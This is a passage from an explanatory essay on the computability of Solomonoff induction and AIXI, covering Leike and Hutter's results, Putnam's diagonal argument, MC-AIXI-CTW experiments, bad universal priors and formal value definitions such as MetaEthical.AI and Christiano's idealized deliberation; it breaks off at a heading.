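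Some researchers interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of death. Sterkenburg objects that if the framework can encode anything as a sequence of percepts, it could encode the end of the universe too. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death, and they suggest that it could equally represent total ignorance about what comes next. They calculate values with the Choquet integral, a form of averaging that in effect assumes the worst about the missing probability. When rewards cannot be negative, the worst case is to receive no further reward, and the integral gives the same result as the recursive value. This definition of value therefore does not depend on a belief that environments end. For goals other than reward, they find that the Choquet integral has slightly better computability than an ordinary expected value.

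### What was proved about AIXI

Leike and Hutter's proof covers less than the usual summary, "AIXI is not limit computable", which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats in a footnote. They give an upper and a lower bound for each version of the agent. The upper bound is a class that contains some suitable policy. The lower bound is a hardness result. For example, a policy is Π₂-hard if a program can turn every Π₂ question into a question about which action the policy takes.

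| Version of the agent | Optimal | Epsilon-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI, iterative value, infinite horizon | not limit computable (in Δ₄, Π₂-hard) | not limit computable (in Δ₃, Π₂-hard) |
| AIXI, iterative value, finite lifetime | undetermined (in Δ₃, Σ₁-hard) | limit computable (in Δ₂, Σ₁-hard) |
| AIXI, recursive value, infinite horizon or finite lifetime | undetermined (in Δ₃, Σ₁-hard) | limit computable (in Δ₂, Σ₁-hard) |
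| Agent that knows its environment, which is computable and never ends | limit computable (in Δ₂) | computable (in Δ₁) |

"Undetermined" means the bounds do not show whether the policy is limit computable. The hardness results for AIXI hold only for specially built universal machines, but AIXI is uncomputable on every universal machine.

The negative result therefore applies to the original definition with an infinite horizon. For the recursive version, the third level is only an upper bound, and a Σ₁-hard policy may well be limit computable. Leike made the recursive value the standard one in his thesis but still wrote that ties make AIXI not limit computable by default. The construction with ties proves this for an agent that knows it is in one particular semicomputable environment. But AIXI acts on its universal mixture, and these papers don't show that the mixture produces the same kind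 of ties.

The last row of the table shows that planning does not make AIXI uncomputable. An agent that knows its environment can ignore everything beyond a certain horizon. If each reward counts half as much as the one before and the margin is 0.01, looking eight cycles ahead is enough, because the later rewards total less than half the margin. This planning may still be intractable if there are many actions and percepts, but a program can finish it. Allowing AIXI a margin does not make it computable, because it has to learn from a mixture of all programs, including those that stop producing output.

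### One fixed lifetime

The table treats the length of a finite lifetime as an input, but for one fixed lifetime, AIXI's policy is trivially computable. Take an agent that lives for ten cycles, with two possible actions and four possible percepts in each. A policy for this agent is a lookup table with one entry for each sequence of percepts it might have seen before acting, or 1 + 4 + 16 + ... + 4⁹ = 349,525 entries. Each entry is a single bit, so the lookup table takes up about 44 kilobytes. At least one such table is optimal, and a very short program can look up the agent's actions in it.

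There are more than 10¹⁰⁵'⁰⁰⁰ possible tables, and no general method can pick out an optimal one for every lifetime. Similarly, one of the two programs "print yes" and "print no" correctly answers whether Antihydra halts, but knowing this doesn't help anyone find out which one is correct. Leike and Hutter therefore ask about the function that takes any lifetime m and outputs an optimal policy for it.

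Every bounded system has a finite lifetime, so a table of its ideal behaviour exists, and the behaviour is computable in that sense. A designer still needs a way to find the table, or at least to recognize it, and uncomputability is about whether there is a general method for that.

### Later results on agents that explore and play games

Epsilon-optimal AIXI comes within epsilon of the best reward expected under its own mixture, which may be far below the best reward available in its actual environment. In his thesis, Leike describes universal machines whose weights make the agent expect such bad results from exploring that it never explores. Leike and Hutter constructed a different limit-computable agent that explores on purpose whenever it expects to learn enough. In any computable environment, including random ones, the average gap between its value and the optimal value shrinks to zero.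 It achieves this partly by walking into traps, because every action counts as optimal once the agent can't escape.

AIXI learns well if its actual environment is among its hypotheses, which include every computable environment. But an environment that contains a second AIXI is not computable, because AIXI isn't. Two agents cannot simply simulate each other either, because the first would have to simulate the second simulating the first, and so on without end. In game theory, the grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that includes the best responses to beliefs about that same class.

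*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) solves it with a reflective oracle, which answers queries about programs that may themselves query it. A program can query whether the probability that some program outputs a certain symbol is above p. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p, and may answer at random if it is exactly p. Suppose a program queries whether its own probability of outputting 0 is above 1/2, then outputs 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. An ordinary oracle could not answer correctly. A reflective oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, so the program outputs 0 with probability exactly 1/2, which is the case where a random answer is allowed.

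The first construction of such an oracle was so indirect that the oracle might have fallen outside the arithmetical hierarchy. But a limit-computable reflective oracle exists. Wyeth and colleagues use it to define limit-computable players that draw one hypothesis at random according to their current beliefs and act for a while as if it were true. They prove that in any computable game, even one whose rules the players do not know at first, the probability that each player is within epsilon of its best response to the others converges to 1. This considerably extends the result for a single agent, since the players learn about opponents as sophisticated as themselves while everything stays at the level of Δ₂. However, all the players consult the same oracle, and the theorem gives no bound on how long a program must run before its guesses at the oracle's answers are accurate.

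### Whether an ideal has to be limit computable

Leike and Hutter set out to find a limit-computable perfect agent because they hold that any ideal of perfect prediction or action must be at least limit computable. They write that answers to the question of how to learn or act in theory "are useless if they cannot be approximated in practice", a requirement that rules out everything above the limit-computable level. They posit this requirement without arguing for it at length.

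If they are right, M and its rescaled version can serve as ideals of prediction, but M̄ cannot, at least on the machines for which the proof works. Hutter's original infinite-horizon AIXI would also fail to qualify as an ideal, while epsilon-optimal AIXI with the recursive value and the game players of Wyeth and colleagues would qualify. Researchers would then have to check the exact details of a definition before using it as a guide, because two definitions that agree in every environment that never ends can differ in whether they qualify.

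The requirement seems too strict as a necessary condition when applied to exact policies. An agent that must break ties in a fixed way can fail it, as in the twin primes example, even though choosing between equally good actions doesn't affect its reward. The requirement makes more sense for the value an agent attains, where an epsilon margin is enough to meet it. An ideal that fails could still be useful if it led researchers to a nearby one that passes, as the original AIXI did.

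Sterkenburg doubts that limit computability is enough for a predictor to be carried out by computation. A forecaster using a limit-computable method must announce a probability in every round, and so must decide when to stop improving the current guess. If a program makes that decision, the forecaster is in effect using a computable predictor, which cannot be universally reliable. If no program can make it, the method cannot be carried out by computation. He also shows that extending the class of permitted methods doesn't help, because no limit-computable predictor does as well as every other limit-computable predictor, and the same holds at every higher level of the hierarchy.

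## What computable approximations of Solomonoff induction and AIXI keep and lose

### Putnam's diagonal argument

Any stopping rule that a program can follow turns a limit-computable method into a computable predictor, and every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. Hilary Putnam published the argument in 1963 as an objection to Rudolf Carnap's attempt to work out a formal logic of induction. Putnam wanted an inductive method to be computable and to detect every computable pattern eventually, and he proved that no method can do both. Sterkenburg gives a version of the proof in a few lines.

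Let p be a computable predictor, which takes the bits so far and outputs the probability that the next bit is a 1. We build a sequence against it one bit at a time. At each step we run p on the bits so far and write whichever bit has the lower probability, or a 0 if the two are equal. Since p is computable, a program can do this, so the sequence is computable. But p never gives the bit that actually comes next a probability above 0.5. Nothing in the sequence is random, so a reliable predictor's probabilities for the correct bits would approach 1. (If p's outputs are exact only to within 0.01, we cannot always recognize a tie. We can still write the bit with the lower estimate, and its true probability is then never above 0.51.)

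A simple case is the rule of succession, which gives a 1 the probability (s + 1)/(n + 2) after n bits, of which s were ones. The rule starts at 1/2, so we write a 0. It then gives 1/3, so we write a 1, then 2/4, so we write a 0, then 2/5, so we write a 1. The result is the obvious pattern 010101..., but the rule's forecasts stay close to one half forever. We can repair the rule by adding the hypothesis that the bits alternate. But the repaired predictor is also computable, so the same construction yields a new sequence that defeats it, and this happens after every repair.

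How much this matters depends on where the data come from. A predictor that averages over all sources within some fixed time limit can be reliable for every one of them, so the sequence that defeats it has to come from a slower source. Nature may contain few sources that do the opposite of what a given program forecasts. But in rock-paper-scissors, an opponent with a copy of the program and a little more computing power would win every round against a player who always acted on its forecasts.

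### Why better approximations do not become reliable

Approximations may not become as reliable as the ideal, even as they get closer to it. The philosopher of science John Norton distinguishes between the limit of a series of systems and the limit of their properties, which the limit system may not have. For example, if an ellipsoid with a radius of 1 at its waist is stretched lengthwise, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. The shape itself approaches an infinitely long cylinder, for which the ratio is 2, so using the cylinder's ratio would give the wrong answer for every very long ellipsoid.

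Solomonoff induction is a similar case. Let pₖ be the predictor that always uses the stage-k approximation and gives even odds when stage k has not found a program that fits the data. After any given string, the forecasts of pₖ converge on those of the Solomonoff predictor as k grows, so the Solomonoff predictor is the limit system. By Putnam's argument, every pₖ has a long-run error of at least 1/2 on some computable sequence. More computation changes which sequences cause this error but does not eliminate them. The limit of the worst long-run errors is therefore at least 1/2, while the Solomonoff predictor's worst long-run error on computable sequences is zero.

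Some stage k of the approximation still gives forecasts within 0.01 of the ideal ones for every string of up to a million bits, because there are only finitely many such strings. A bounded system that will make only a million forecasts would lose almost nothing by using that stage. But, as with the busy beaver numbers, no general method can find k.

### Neth's dilemma

Losing universal reliability also weakens the usual answer to a different objection, that Solomonoff's theory depends on an arbitrary choice of universal machine. Sterkenburg cites an argument by the philosopher Neth (2023) that a defender of the theory cannot answer this objection and the objection from uncomputability at the same time. In outline, it goes like this:

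1. Different universal machines give different priors, whose forecasts can disagree widely after any finite amount of data.
2. The defender replies that the disagreement washes out. All Solomonoff priors agree about which outcomes have probability zero, and a standard theorem says that predictors that agree on this will, with probability 1, converge on the same forecasts as data accumulate.
3. No bounded system can compute any of these priors. The defender replies that it can use an approximation.
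4. An approximation that a bounded system actually uses is a computable predictor.
5. Every computable predictor gives probability zero to some computable sequence, since the sequence in Putnam's proof at least halves the remaining probability with every bit. Two approximations can differ about which sequences these are.
6. If they do differ, the theorem in step 2 does not apply to them, and they may disagree forever.

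The convergence argument therefore requires priors that nobody can use, so anyone who relies on approximations has to justify the choice of machine in some other way.

Two very crude approximations show how long the disagreement can last. One mixes two hypotheses, that a coin lands heads with probability 0.2 or with probability 0.6. The other mixes 0.4 and 0.9. Both start with equal weights, and the coin is fair. Each pair of one head and one tail multiplies the weight of 0.6 relative to 0.2 by (0.6 × 0.4)/(0.2 × 0.8) = 1.5, so after 50 heads and 50 tails, 0.6 has more than 600 million times the weight of 0.2. In the other mixture, the factor favoring 0.4 is even larger. One predictor then gives heads a probability of about 60% and the other about 40%, and more data only bring them closer to those values.

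A Solomonoff predictor would do much better here, because a fair coin is a computable source. Hutter and Muchnik (2006), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, cite a bound due to Solomonoff. If the true source has weight w in the mixture, the expected squared errors over all rounds sum to at most ½ ln(1/w). For a weight of 2⁻²⁰, that is about 6.9, so the forecast is off by 0.1 or more in at most 693 rounds on average. Each of the crude mixtures is off by about 0.1 in almost every round forever.

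Even Solomonoff induction is guaranteed to converge only with probability 1. Hutter and Muchnik prove that some universal priors fail to converge on certain individual sequences, although these sequences pass every computable test of randomness. Such sequences have total probability zero under the true source, so this flaw is minor compared with the failures of computable predictors.

Adding a bias of 0.5 to both mixtures would fix the coin example, and in general two mixtures that both contain the true source converge on data from it. But no computable mixture contains every computable source. The convergence theorem would apply to all acceptable approximations if they were required to agree about which events have probability zero. They would have to agree about sets of sequences as well as single ones, since both coin mixtures give probability zero to every single infinite sequence and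 still disagree forever. But they would then all share an assumption about which computable patterns cannot occur, and a universal prior was supposed to make such assumptions unnecessary.

A physical system's forecasts and choices all come from finite computations, and infinitely many uncomputable priors would fit them equally well. A defender might also say that one of these priors is the system's real prior and that the approximations are only a tool for reporting it, but it is hard to see what would make this true. The dilemma therefore seems sound as an argument about guarantees, though it does not show how often two sensible approximations disagree about data people are likely to meet.

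### The gold-standard defence

Solomonoff thought a method had to be uncomputable to be complete, meaning able to find any regularity that a program can describe. Putnam's argument supports him, since every computable predictor misses some computable pattern. A defender can add that every usable method misses some regularities, and that a complete standard helps people see which ones. In practice, people limit the length of the programs and the number of steps they may run, and raise both limits as computers improve. The approximations approach the original definition as the limits go to infinity. Sterkenburg grants that larger limits give better approximations in a clear sense, and that this could be a fitting picture of progress in machine learning.

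However, he also points out that every computable prediction method counts as an approximation of some Solomonoff predictor. For example, we can design a universal machine on which the program 0 runs a poor method, such as always forecasting 50%, and every other program has to start with a thousand ones. This machine is still universal, because it can run any program once the ones are added to the front. But if we limit programs to 1,000 bits, only the poor method is left. So approximating Solomonoff induction does not distinguish one computable prediction method from another.

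Fixing the universal machine in advance would block this trick, but we would then need a reason to choose that machine. Universal reliability isn't such a reason, because all universal machines lead to it equally. We also can't use it to judge which of two approximations is better in the short run, because neither has it. Even with a fixed machine, the ideal includes no rule for when to stop computing, so someone still has to decide.

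Sterkenburg also doubts that the theory supports Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple hypotheses. The proof of universal reliability needs only that every computable source has some positive weight. Feeding a universal machine suitably biased bits instead of fair coin flips also yields exactly the same family of priors, and program length then no longer fixes a program's weight. The objection seems right about long-run reliability, but the weights matter in the short run, since a source with weight 2⁻²⁰ has an error bound of 6.9 and one with weight 2⁻²⁰⁰ has a bound of 69. Still, the theory does not determine which sources should get the larger weights.

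### AIXItl

Hutter's computable version of AIXI, AIXItl, limits programs to length l and running time t. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) describes an agent that, in each cycle, runs all programs of less than l bits for less than t steps, then picks the output with the highest provable lower bound on its true value. Each program estimates the reward its proposed action will bring, and without the proofs, the agent could select a program just because its estimate was inflated. The resulting agent is optimal among those within the two limits whose estimates it can verify.

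AIXItl requires too much computation to be useful in practice. There are almost 2ˡ programs shorter than l bits, and each can run for t steps per cycle, so a cycle can take about 2ˡ × t steps, in addition to the search for proofs. If l is 100, enough for about twelve characters of text, and t is a million, one cycle can take more than 10³⁶ steps. A supercomputer performing 10¹⁸ steps per second would need about 40 billion years to choose a single action, and each extra bit of program length would double the time.

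AIXItl also depends on what its proof system can prove. Leike constructs a universal prior, the Gödel prior, that stops AIXItl from taking any action.

### MC-AIXI-CTW

Veness and colleagues built MC-AIXI-CTW, an agent that runs on an ordinary workstation, and they describe it as the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI. It replaces both of the computationally demanding parts of AIXI's formula.

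For prediction, the agent replaces the mixture of all programs with a mixture of prediction suffix trees. Each tree gives the next bit a probability that depends only on the last few bits of the history. For example, a tree might give one probability if the last bit was a 0, and one of two others if it was a 1, depending on the bit before that. The number of possible trees grows quickly with depth, from 5 of depth 2 or less to 458,330 of depth 5 or less. An existing algorithm, context tree weighting (CTW), computes the exact weighted average over all trees up to a chosen depth, giving smaller trees more weight. The work for each new bit grows only in proportion to the depth. The agent used depths of 32 to 96 bits.

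For planning, the agent replaces AIXI's alternating maxima and sums with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures, favoring actions that have gone well so far. In the tic-tac-toe test, the agent looked nine cycles ahead, with 9 possible actions and 19,683 possible observations in each. An exhaustive search would have to cover about 10⁴⁷ futures, even without counting rewards. With a well-trained model, 2,500 sampled futures per move were enough for nearly optimal play.

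Veness and colleagues tested the agent on eight small problems and one very large one. The agent started each one without knowing the rules. In Tiger, for example, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a pot of gold is behind the other. The agent loses 1 point each time it listens, and listening indicates the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. It loses 100 points for opening the tiger's door and earns 10 for finding the gold. In Extended Tiger, finding the gold earns 30 points, but the agent has to stand up before it can open a door and can only hear the tiger while sitting. The table gives the resources the agent needed to come close to optimal play on the eight small problems. Its last column shows the average reward with a simpler planner, which tries each possible first action and then continues at random.

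| Test | Cycles of experience | Sampled futures per move | Seconds per move | Average reward per cycle | Average reward with the simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
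| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In Kuhn poker, the best possible average against this opponent is 1/18 (about 0.056), so the agent learned to play essentially perfectly, though it took five million cycles. It matched or beat two other general learning algorithms on all eight problems. Tree search made a large difference only in Extended Tiger, where the agent has to carry out several steps in the right order. Veness and colleagues think that, on such modest problems, an accurate model matters more than planning several steps ahead.

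The ninth problem was a version of Pacman with about 10⁶⁰ possible states, in which the agent could see only its immediate surroundings. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. It also sometimes moved erratically in long corridors.

AIXI's mixture includes every computable environment, while MC-AIXI-CTW can only learn environments that a tree of limited depth predicts well. This makes it hard to accept the claim in *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*, a 2010 paper on the same approach, that AIXI's generality "can be largely preserved". For example, a few lines of code can print a hundred zeros, then a hundred ones, and so on forever. A tree of depth 96 predicts each bit from the previous 96, so after 96 zeros in a row its input is the same whether four more zeros are coming or none. It settles on a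 probability of about 20% for a 1 at each of the five positions where the previous 96 bits are all zeros, and never learns when the switch will come. Veness and colleagues write that it would be unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound.

The agent also loses AIXI's built-in exploration, because working out the value of new information requires planning far ahead. MC-AIXI-CTW could look only 2 to 12 cycles ahead in these tests, so its designers made it take random actions while it was learning. At the start, it acted randomly 90% to 99.99% of the time, depending on the problem.

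Part of the theory carries over. Veness and colleagues argue that, given enough search, the agent's average reward approaches the best possible as its lifetime grows, in environments where the next percept depends only on a fixed number of recent cycles and no mistake is permanent. They admit that the argument is not fully rigorous, because it relies on a theorem about countable sets of models, and their set of trees is uncountable.

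More recent work still uses the same small problems. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) introduces AIQI-CTW, which also uses context tree weighting but chooses actions without a tree search and needs much less time per action than MC-AIXI-CTW. With a restricted computing budget, it did better than MC-AIXI-CTW on biased rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid.

### Neural networks as approximate Solomonoff predictors

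Some researchers have suggested that neural networks approximate Solomonoff induction without being designed to. Sterkenburg mentions Young and Witbrock (2025), who interpret transformers, the networks behind today's language models, this way. He looks more closely at Mingard and colleagues (2025), who studied networks that compute Boolean functions, which map each string of 0s and 1s to a single 0 or 1.

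Mingard and colleagues gave the networks' parameters random values and found that the networks computed simple functions far more often than complicated ones. The probability of a function f roughly followed 2 to the power of −K̃(f), where K̃(f) estimates the complexity of f by how short a standard compression method, Lempel-Ziv, can make its description. The choice of distribution for the random values made little difference. If the regularities in real data are also mostly simple, this bias could help explain why networks often do well on examples they were not trained on. Mingard and colleagues see a qualitative similarity to Solomonoff induction, which also includes every hypothesis and gives exponentially more weight to simpler ones.

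Sterkenburg finds the result interesting but objects to treating this bias as a stand-in for a universal one. Every predictor corresponds to some way of measuring description length, so every predictor favors what is simple by some measure. The compression method also differs greatly from Kolmogorov complexity in some cases. The digits of π, for example, have low Kolmogorov complexity, but a network whose bias followed the compressor would treat them as complex. He thinks researchers should instead ask which kinds of data a network's bias suits.

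Putnam's argument also applies to neural networks. A network is a computable predictor whether its parameters are fixed after training or keep changing by a fixed rule, so some computable sequence defeats it. Larger networks and longer training may greatly extend the range of patterns a network can find, but they cannot enable it to learn to predict every computable sequence, which Solomonoff's predictor can do.

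### Universal priors that make AIXI misbehave

Even without approximation, AIXI's behavior depends heavily on the choice of universal machine, which determines its prior. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a badly chosen prior can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy.

Let π be the policy and ξ an ordinary universal mixture. Leike and Hutter define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever deviates, ν gives it a reward of 0 forever. They then define a new mixture:

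$$\xi'=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

This mixture, called a dogmatic prior, is still universal because every environment in ξ keeps a positive weight. With ε = 0.01, the agent starts out about 99% sure that it is in ν. While it follows π, the two parts of the mixture give identical predictions, so no observation can make it less sure. Deviating from π has an expected value of at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099, because only the ξ part can still give reward. The agent therefore sticks to π as long as the average reward it expects under ξ is above 0.01.

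Suppose the left of two levers always gives a reward of 0.02 and the right always gives 1. If π is the policy of always pulling the left lever, the agent may follow it for its whole life. It would learn to predict the left lever's reward but never learn what the right one gives. Likewise, when AIXI is rewarded for each bit it predicts correctly, a dogmatic prior can make it follow a policy that gets only one bit in three right, which is worse than guessing at random.

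Solomonoff's predictor can recover from a bad prior because it sees the next bit whatever it forecasts, and wrong hypotheses lose weight. AIXI's actions determine what it observes, so a bad prior can keep it from ever seeing the evidence that would correct the prior. AIXI therefore has no counterpart to the invariance theorem for Kolmogorov complexity.

Leike and Hutter also construct an indifference prior for an agent with a lifetime of m cycles. Their machine uses the first m bits of every program as a key that scrambles the agent's m actions. With two possible actions, each bit of the key either keeps the corresponding action or swaps it for the other one. All keys have equal weight, so every sequence of actions leads to the same predictions, and every policy is optimal. The construction is artificial because every program on this machine must be longer than m bits.

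Requiring a natural universal machine doesn't rule out every such dogmatic prior. Suppose, for example, that a machine counts as natural if it and a standard machine can each imitate the other with a short interpreter. With ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine can run the standard machine's programs by adding only 7 bits to each. In the other direction, the interpreter mainly has to encode π, ε and the standard machine, which takes few bits if π is something like "always pull left". Leike and Hutter also point out that such a requirement only moves the problem to the choice of the standard machine.

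These results undermine claims that AIXI is optimal in an objective sense. Shane Legg and Hutter had proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its expected reward across all environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI scores highest if the measure uses AIXI's own prior. But an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a measure that uses a different prior, and on some measures doing nothing scores close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy, including AIXI, is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This is because for each policy there are computable environments that reward it and punish other policies.

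A computable policy can come as close as one likes to AIXI's expected reward. If each reward counts half as much as the one before, a lookup table of AIXI's first ten actions for every possible history gets within 1/1,024 of it. Computable approximations cannot keep universal reliability in prediction, however, which depends on the infinite future. Nobody has a general method for finding the table, and it is not worth having if the prior is dogmatic.

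### What guidance survives

The most useful result that computable predictors keep is a bound on how much more a mixture of predictors can lose than any predictor in it. Suppose a predictor loses log₂(1/q) bits in each round, where q is the probability it gave to the bit that came next. Sterkenburg shows that the mixture's total loss exceeds that of any predictor in it by at most log₂(1/w), where w is that predictor's starting weight. This holds for every sequence, whatever its length or source. A mixture of a million equally weighted predictors loses at most 20 bits more than the best of them, even over a billion rounds.

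On the sequence that Putnam's argument uses to defeat such a mixture, the mixture loses at least one bit per round, which is the loss from always forecasting 50%. By the bound, each of the million predictors has lost at least n − 20 bits after n rounds, so none of them would have done noticeably better. A computable mixture can therefore predict nearly as well as any predictor it includes, even though it cannot be reliable for every computable source.

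Veness and colleagues adapt a similar bound of Hutter's to agents, and it holds even if the true environment is missing from the mixture. The model with the best combination of starting weight and closeness to the truth sets the limit on total squared error. When the mixture of biases 0.2 and 0.6 predicts a fair coin, the bound allows a long-run squared error of about 0.0204 per flip, summed over heads and tails, and the actual error is 0.02. The error can therefore stay small without the true source if the mixture includes a model close to it.

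These bounds make the advice to include many hypotheses more substantive than Sterkenburg allows, because they limit how much loss following it can add. Doubling the number of equally weighted predictors adds at most one bit of loss, so the main reason to leave one out is the time it takes to run. But the bounds hold for any mixture, universal or not, so they are just as useful without Solomonoff induction. They also do not help anyone decide which predictors to try first when there is time for only a few, a choice that requires knowledge of the data at hand.

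The advice for agents is different, because a large mixture does not protect them against a bad prior. Leike and Hutter recommend adding an exploration component. One option, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also mentions, is Thompson sampling. The agent draws a hypothesis at random and acts on it for a while, as the game players of Wyeth and colleagues do. The prior matters less in some tasks. An agent that cares only about the next reward succeeds at sequence prediction with any universal prior, because a threat of future punishment has no effect on it. An agent that looks further and further ahead also learns to act optimally in environments with a fixed set of visible states where no mistake is permanent.

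Exploring is dangerous where mistakes can be permanent. The exploring agent that Leike and Hutter discuss must sometimes take actions that it expects to turn out extremely badly. They leave open what a good optimality criterion for such agents would be.

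## Definitions of value that no program can evaluate

AIXI's formula doesn't specify what deserves a reward, and a value definition is meant to fill that gap. Nobody has listed everything people care about, so the most detailed proposals use indirect normativity. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines this as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. The value definition then describes a process that would produce the values, and the AI has to find out what they are. In three such proposals, we can separate the parts that no program can compute from the parts that are computable but would take too much computation.

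### MetaEthical.AI

June Ku wrote the value definition MetaEthical.AI as a program in setlX, a language based on set theory. In *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, Ku (2019) summed up the project as "AIXI for Friendliness". The main function takes a complete causal model of the world and similar models of the adult human brains in it, and outputs a goal for an AI. Ku assumes that these models and unlimited computation are available.

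The program first works out what each brain believes and wants. It searches for a decision algorithm, which describes the brain in terms of beliefs, preferences and choices, and for a mapping from each physical brain state to a state of that algorithm. The mapping must preserve cause and effect. Suppose brain state 17 causes brain state 42, and the mapping translates 17 as "thirsty, and believes the glass holds water" and 42 as "reaches for the glass". The algorithm must then also move from the first of these translated states to the second.

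Many useless mappings pass this test. We could give every brain state its own name and copy the physics, or translate every state as "exists". *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* sets out the further criteria Ku uses to exclude such mappings. The best algorithm greatly compresses the brain's causal behavior, assigns coherent probabilities, acts rationally by its own preferences and explains as much as possible. Copying the physics fails because it doesn't compress the behavior, and translating every state as "exists" fails because it explains nothing.

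The program then works out what each person would value after better reflection. People have standards for their own preferences, which Ku calls higher-order criteria. For example, someone may think they should care less about status. The program simulates every possible continuation of the person's brain, meaning every way the person might go on to think and change, and combines their preferences. A continuation counts for more if it is likely, if its decisions about what to value satisfy the person's higher-order criteria, and if it is still recognizably the same person. Finally, the program translates each person's preferences into preferences about events in the world and combines them across people.

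### Ku's claim about finite approximation

When a reader doubted that anyone knew how to carry out all these steps, Ku asked the reader to name a specific function that could not be computed. The only uncomputable part Ku knew of was Kolmogorov complexity, which measures the compression, and Ku thought "some finite approximation" could replace it. Ku thought the rest should be computable, though its complexity might be "super-duper exponentially exponential".

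The published outline supports this claim if the models are finite. If a brain model receives 1,000 bits of input at each of 100 steps, there are 2 to the power of 100,000 possible input histories, a number with 30,103 digits. No computer could go through them all, but the list is finite. Even endless reflection would be computable. A deterministic system with n bits of memory and no outside input must repeat a state after at most 2ⁿ steps, after which it loops. A program could check whether the person's values still change within the loop.

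A person with unlimited paper is different, because the notes are extra memory. Such a person can imitate any Turing machine, so determining whether their reflection ever settles is at least as hard as determining whether a program halts. Ku's claim also covers only what happens after the program has its inputs. Ku suggests that the model of the world could come from an oracle or from the AI's own inferences. If the AI uses Solomonoff induction for those inferences, it needs a second uncomputable quantity before the program can start.

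Ku reports that about 42% of the procedures have an automated test, mostly the easier ones, because code for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test on a real one. Ku expects the remaining bugs to be fairly minor. That may be right, but few people have checked the code, and nobody can run the whole program.

When an estimate replaces Kolmogorov complexity, a small error in a measured length can cause a large error in the resulting values. The order of two estimated complexities can reverse as a search goes on, so the program might attribute one decision algorithm to a person after a short search and another after a longer one. The second algorithm would give the person different beliefs and preferences, and every later step starts from these.

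Exact Kolmogorov complexity might not pick out the right values either. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that favoring simple explanations does not reliably identify what an agent wants if we do not know how rational it is. Suppose a man drinks coffee every morning. He may like coffee and choose well, or hate coffee and always choose what he likes least. Both explanations predict the same behavior, and reversing both the preference and the way of choosing adds only a few bits. He may also want nothing and follow fixed habits.

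Two of Ku's other criteria, interpreting people charitably and assuming that they pursue their goals rationally, count against the interpretation that the man hates coffee. Ku also requires the mapping to match both the causes inside the man's brain and his behavior, which gives the program more evidence than Mindermann and Armstrong's observer has. But much of the result depends on how heavily the program weighs charity and rationality against compression, and better approximations of Kolmogorov complexity cannot determine those weights.

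### Christiano's idealized deliberation

The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed an earlier definition that needs no theory of what beliefs and preferences are. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano 2012) defines value by what a person would conclude after a very long deliberation. It starts from a mathematical model of one person's brain, based on a record of that person's inputs and outputs. It then specifies an imaginary environment in which the person can think for centuries with the help of a powerful computer. The AI's goal is whatever utility function the person finally outputs.

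The AI only has to reason about how this deliberation would turn out, not run it, much as people can predict some of a friend's decisions without simulating the friend's brain. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares the definition to letting n be the number of primes below 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰. Although n is easy to define, counting the primes is infeasible. The prime number theorem still gives an estimate of n that is accurate to about one part in 10³⁰, without finding any primes.

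The comparison is limited because human deliberation has no equivalent of the prime number theorem, so the AI would have to rely on what it knows about people. Also, n is computable, since a program could test every smaller number in turn and stop. It therefore resembles only the parts of Christiano's definition that are computable but require too much computation, such as simulating a known brain for a fixed number of years while the simulated person uses a computer of a fixed size. If one second of thought took 10¹⁸ operations (an invented figure), a supercomputer that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second would need five centuries to simulate five centuries of thought, and longer to simulate the imaginary computer as well.

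The model of the person is uncomputable because it relies on finding the simplest programs that reproduce the recorded behavior. Christiano (2011) points out another problem in *Hazards for formal specifications*, which is that the simplest description of a person may be a description of the whole universe. Suppose the laws and starting state of the universe take 10,000 bits, and pointing to one person within it takes another 1,000. A direct description of the person's brain might take trillions of bits. The shortest program would then simulate the universe and read off what the person did. It would not provide a separate model of the person, which is needed to determine what the person would do in the definition's imaginary room. If someone with far greater resources is simulating the person, the shortest program may instead pick out the simulator.

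Christiano called the proposal the first precise goal he knew of that was "not terrible", meaning that pursuing it without restrictions would not obviously lead to terrible consequences. He did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

### QACI

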